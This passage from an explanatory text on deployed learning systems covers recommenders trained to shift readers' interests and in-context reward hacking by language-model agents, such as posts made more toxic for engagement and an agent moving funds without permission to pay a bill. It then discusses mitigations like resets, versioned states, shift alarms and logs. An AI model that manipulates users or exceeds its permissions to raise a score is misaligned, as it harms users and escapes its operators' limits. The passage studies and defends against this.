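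With the outer loop, the recommenders became accurate sooner, and both the readership and its interests changed faster. To separate the two effects, the researchers compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Those with the outer loop had changed their readers more than the others had when accuracy was above about 60%, but less when it was below that. Apparently only fairly accurate recommenders could benefit from the opportunity to influence their readers.

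Rotation did not noticeably reduce the shift on the news site. Each copy of the site developed its own readership, so a recommender that had adapted to one could suit the next one poorly. Without the outer loop, rotation mainly made learning harder.

Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation is crude. They built the influence on readers into it, and seeing an article could never make a reader tired of the subject. The result also depended on the readership changing faster than the readers' interests. It is evidence that the choice of training method can increase a shift, but the 60% figure applies only to this simulation and does not estimate the size of the shift on real sites.

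None of these learners adapted in its activations. The outer loop selected weights, and the recommender saw only the current reader's type, with no history. The experiments therefore show that a learner's behavior depends on the period over which it is scored, but not that in-context learners manipulate their users. The scoring period matters for in-context learners too. Memory-based meta-learning from rewards scores a network on its whole encounter with a task. If the users in training react to what the service does, a network with memory could learn to influence each person differently, in ways that increase its reward.

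Training on recorded histories is safer in this respect, because predictions can't change a recording. The error about the sports reader could still occur, but training would not reward it for its effect on later data. But companies can add an outer loop without meaning to. If an operator runs 20 versions of a recommender for a month each and keeps the ones with the best results, the operator is selecting weights by their effects over a month, much as population-based training does.

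### Feedback loops within a single context

Language-model agents can produce a similar effect without selection of weights. In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), Pan, Jones and colleagues studied models whose outputs change the world and whose later inputs reflect those changes. They define in-context reward hacking as occurring when a model improves on an objective during use and, in doing so, causes harmful side effects. For example, an agent that writes posts to attract attention can read its earlier posts and make the next ones more controversial, which increases both engagement and toxicity.

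In that example, the agent refines its outputs. It can also refine its plan. For example, an agent told to pay a bill may get an error message because the account has too little money, and then move funds from another account without permission. The error message is ordinary feedback, and users usually want agents to work around errors. Pan and colleagues conclude that tests on fixed data sets miss the worst behavior, because it appears only after the agent's actions have had consequences. They recommend testing with more rounds of feedback, more kinds of simulated feedback and unusual events.

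Like the model that edited its own reward function, these agents had an explicit goal to improve on. Even so, the examples show that fixed weights don't prevent a service from drifting toward harmful methods. Multi-attempt training could make this worse because it rewards an agent for using feedback well, and if the score leaves out side effects, it may reward harmful uses too. Scoring compliance as well, as in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, can counter this.

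### Practical responses and their costs

For tabular predictors, operators can come close to restoring Drexler's separation. TabPFN can process the known cases once, save the resulting state and reuse it for every new case. Hollmann and colleagues introduced this for speed. With 10,000 rows and ten columns, it cut prediction time on an ordinary processor from 32 seconds to 0.1 seconds. An operator can also test a saved state, approve it and give it a version number, so that the service learns only when somebody builds a new state. The service then can't respond to anything that has happened since the last state was built, which would be a serious drawback during a new wave of fraud.

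Services that follow individual users or tasks need a different measure, and the simplest is to clear their memory regularly. This removes useful records along with outdated and planted ones, so the service has to relearn what it lost. For example, if a learner predicts tosses of a coin whose bias could be anything, starting over every ten tosses loses about 0.12 bits per toss because it has to relearn the bias. Starting over every 100 tosses reduces the loss to about 0.03 bits. A reset has to cover written notes and saved states as well as the context window. It also doesn't undo the service's influence on users, so a recommender that has changed a reader's interests will encounter the changed interests again after the reset.

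Limiting the context is less drastic, but it requires a method for choosing which records to keep. *TabDivER* (2026) shows how choosing the records most similar to the current case can fail on business data in which the test cases come later than the known ones. The predictor TabDPT, which uses the most similar past rows as its context, tended to pick outdated rows that looked like the current case but followed an older rule. A more varied selection compensated for this. But the more varied selection worsened the predictions of TabICL, another predictor, which could take in a much larger random sample. Operators would therefore have to test a selection method with the model they use.

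Tests also have to match the way the service will be used. *Beyond IID* gives the example of two analysts with the same payment records. One looks for fraud among past payments and can test a model on a random sample of them. The other wants to stop fraud as it happens and has to test on payments made after the ones the model was trained on, because a random sample would make the model look better than it is. Testing on later data means keeping the most recent records out of training, and these are often the most useful. Later data also doesn't show how people will respond to the new service, because the people in those records were responding to the old one. To find that out, the operator needs a simulation or a cautious trial with real users.

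After deployment, a shift in the data may do harm for weeks before the correct answers arrive. Nguyen and colleagues built an alarm for tabular predictors that doesn't need correct answers for the new cases. It briefly retrains the last part of the network to stay correct on a small set of old cases with known answers while changing its original predictions on the new batch. If the new cases resemble the old ones, these goals conflict, and the loss on the old cases stays high. If the new cases are very different, the network can change its predictions on them with little effect on the old cases. The alarm therefore goes off when the loss on the old cases is unusually low.

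The operator first runs this procedure on batches known to be normal. With $K$ such runs and an alarm threshold at the lowest fraction $\alpha$ of the results, the chance of a false alarm on a normal batch is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{1}{K+1},$$

or 6% for $\alpha = 0.05$ and 99 runs. This holds only if the operator fixes all the settings in advance.

There is no similar guarantee that the alarm will detect a harmful shift. The proof covers only extreme shifts, and its condition did not hold on any of the ten data sets where Nguyen and colleagues checked it. When they measured the conflict between the two aims directly, it was weaker for shifted data on nine of the ten, as the method requires. In tests on 14 data sets, the alarm did at least as well as 15 other methods on harmful shifts and gave fewer false alarms on harmless ones. But it uses only the inputs. If payments look the same as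 before and only the rule that makes some of them fraudulent has changed, no method can detect the change without fresh answers.

Logs help people investigate after something has gone wrong. For each decision, the operator would store the context the model received, or a reference to a saved copy, along with the versions of the model and the retrieval software. An investigator can then repeat the decision without some of the records to find out which ones changed it. Logs take up space and may hold private data that users have a right to delete. They also don't show what the network inferred from the records. Agents that keep written notes are easier to check, and a person could approve important notes before the agent uses them, though that would slow its learning.

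A recommender's log should include everything it showed, not only what people clicked. The operator could also fill a small share of places on the page at random, say one in 50, and record the response. In the earlier example, the random places would show sports and politics equally often, and enough clicks would reveal that the reader is equally interested in both. This would make the page slightly worse for everyone, and it couldn't reveal what the reader would have liked if the service had never existed.
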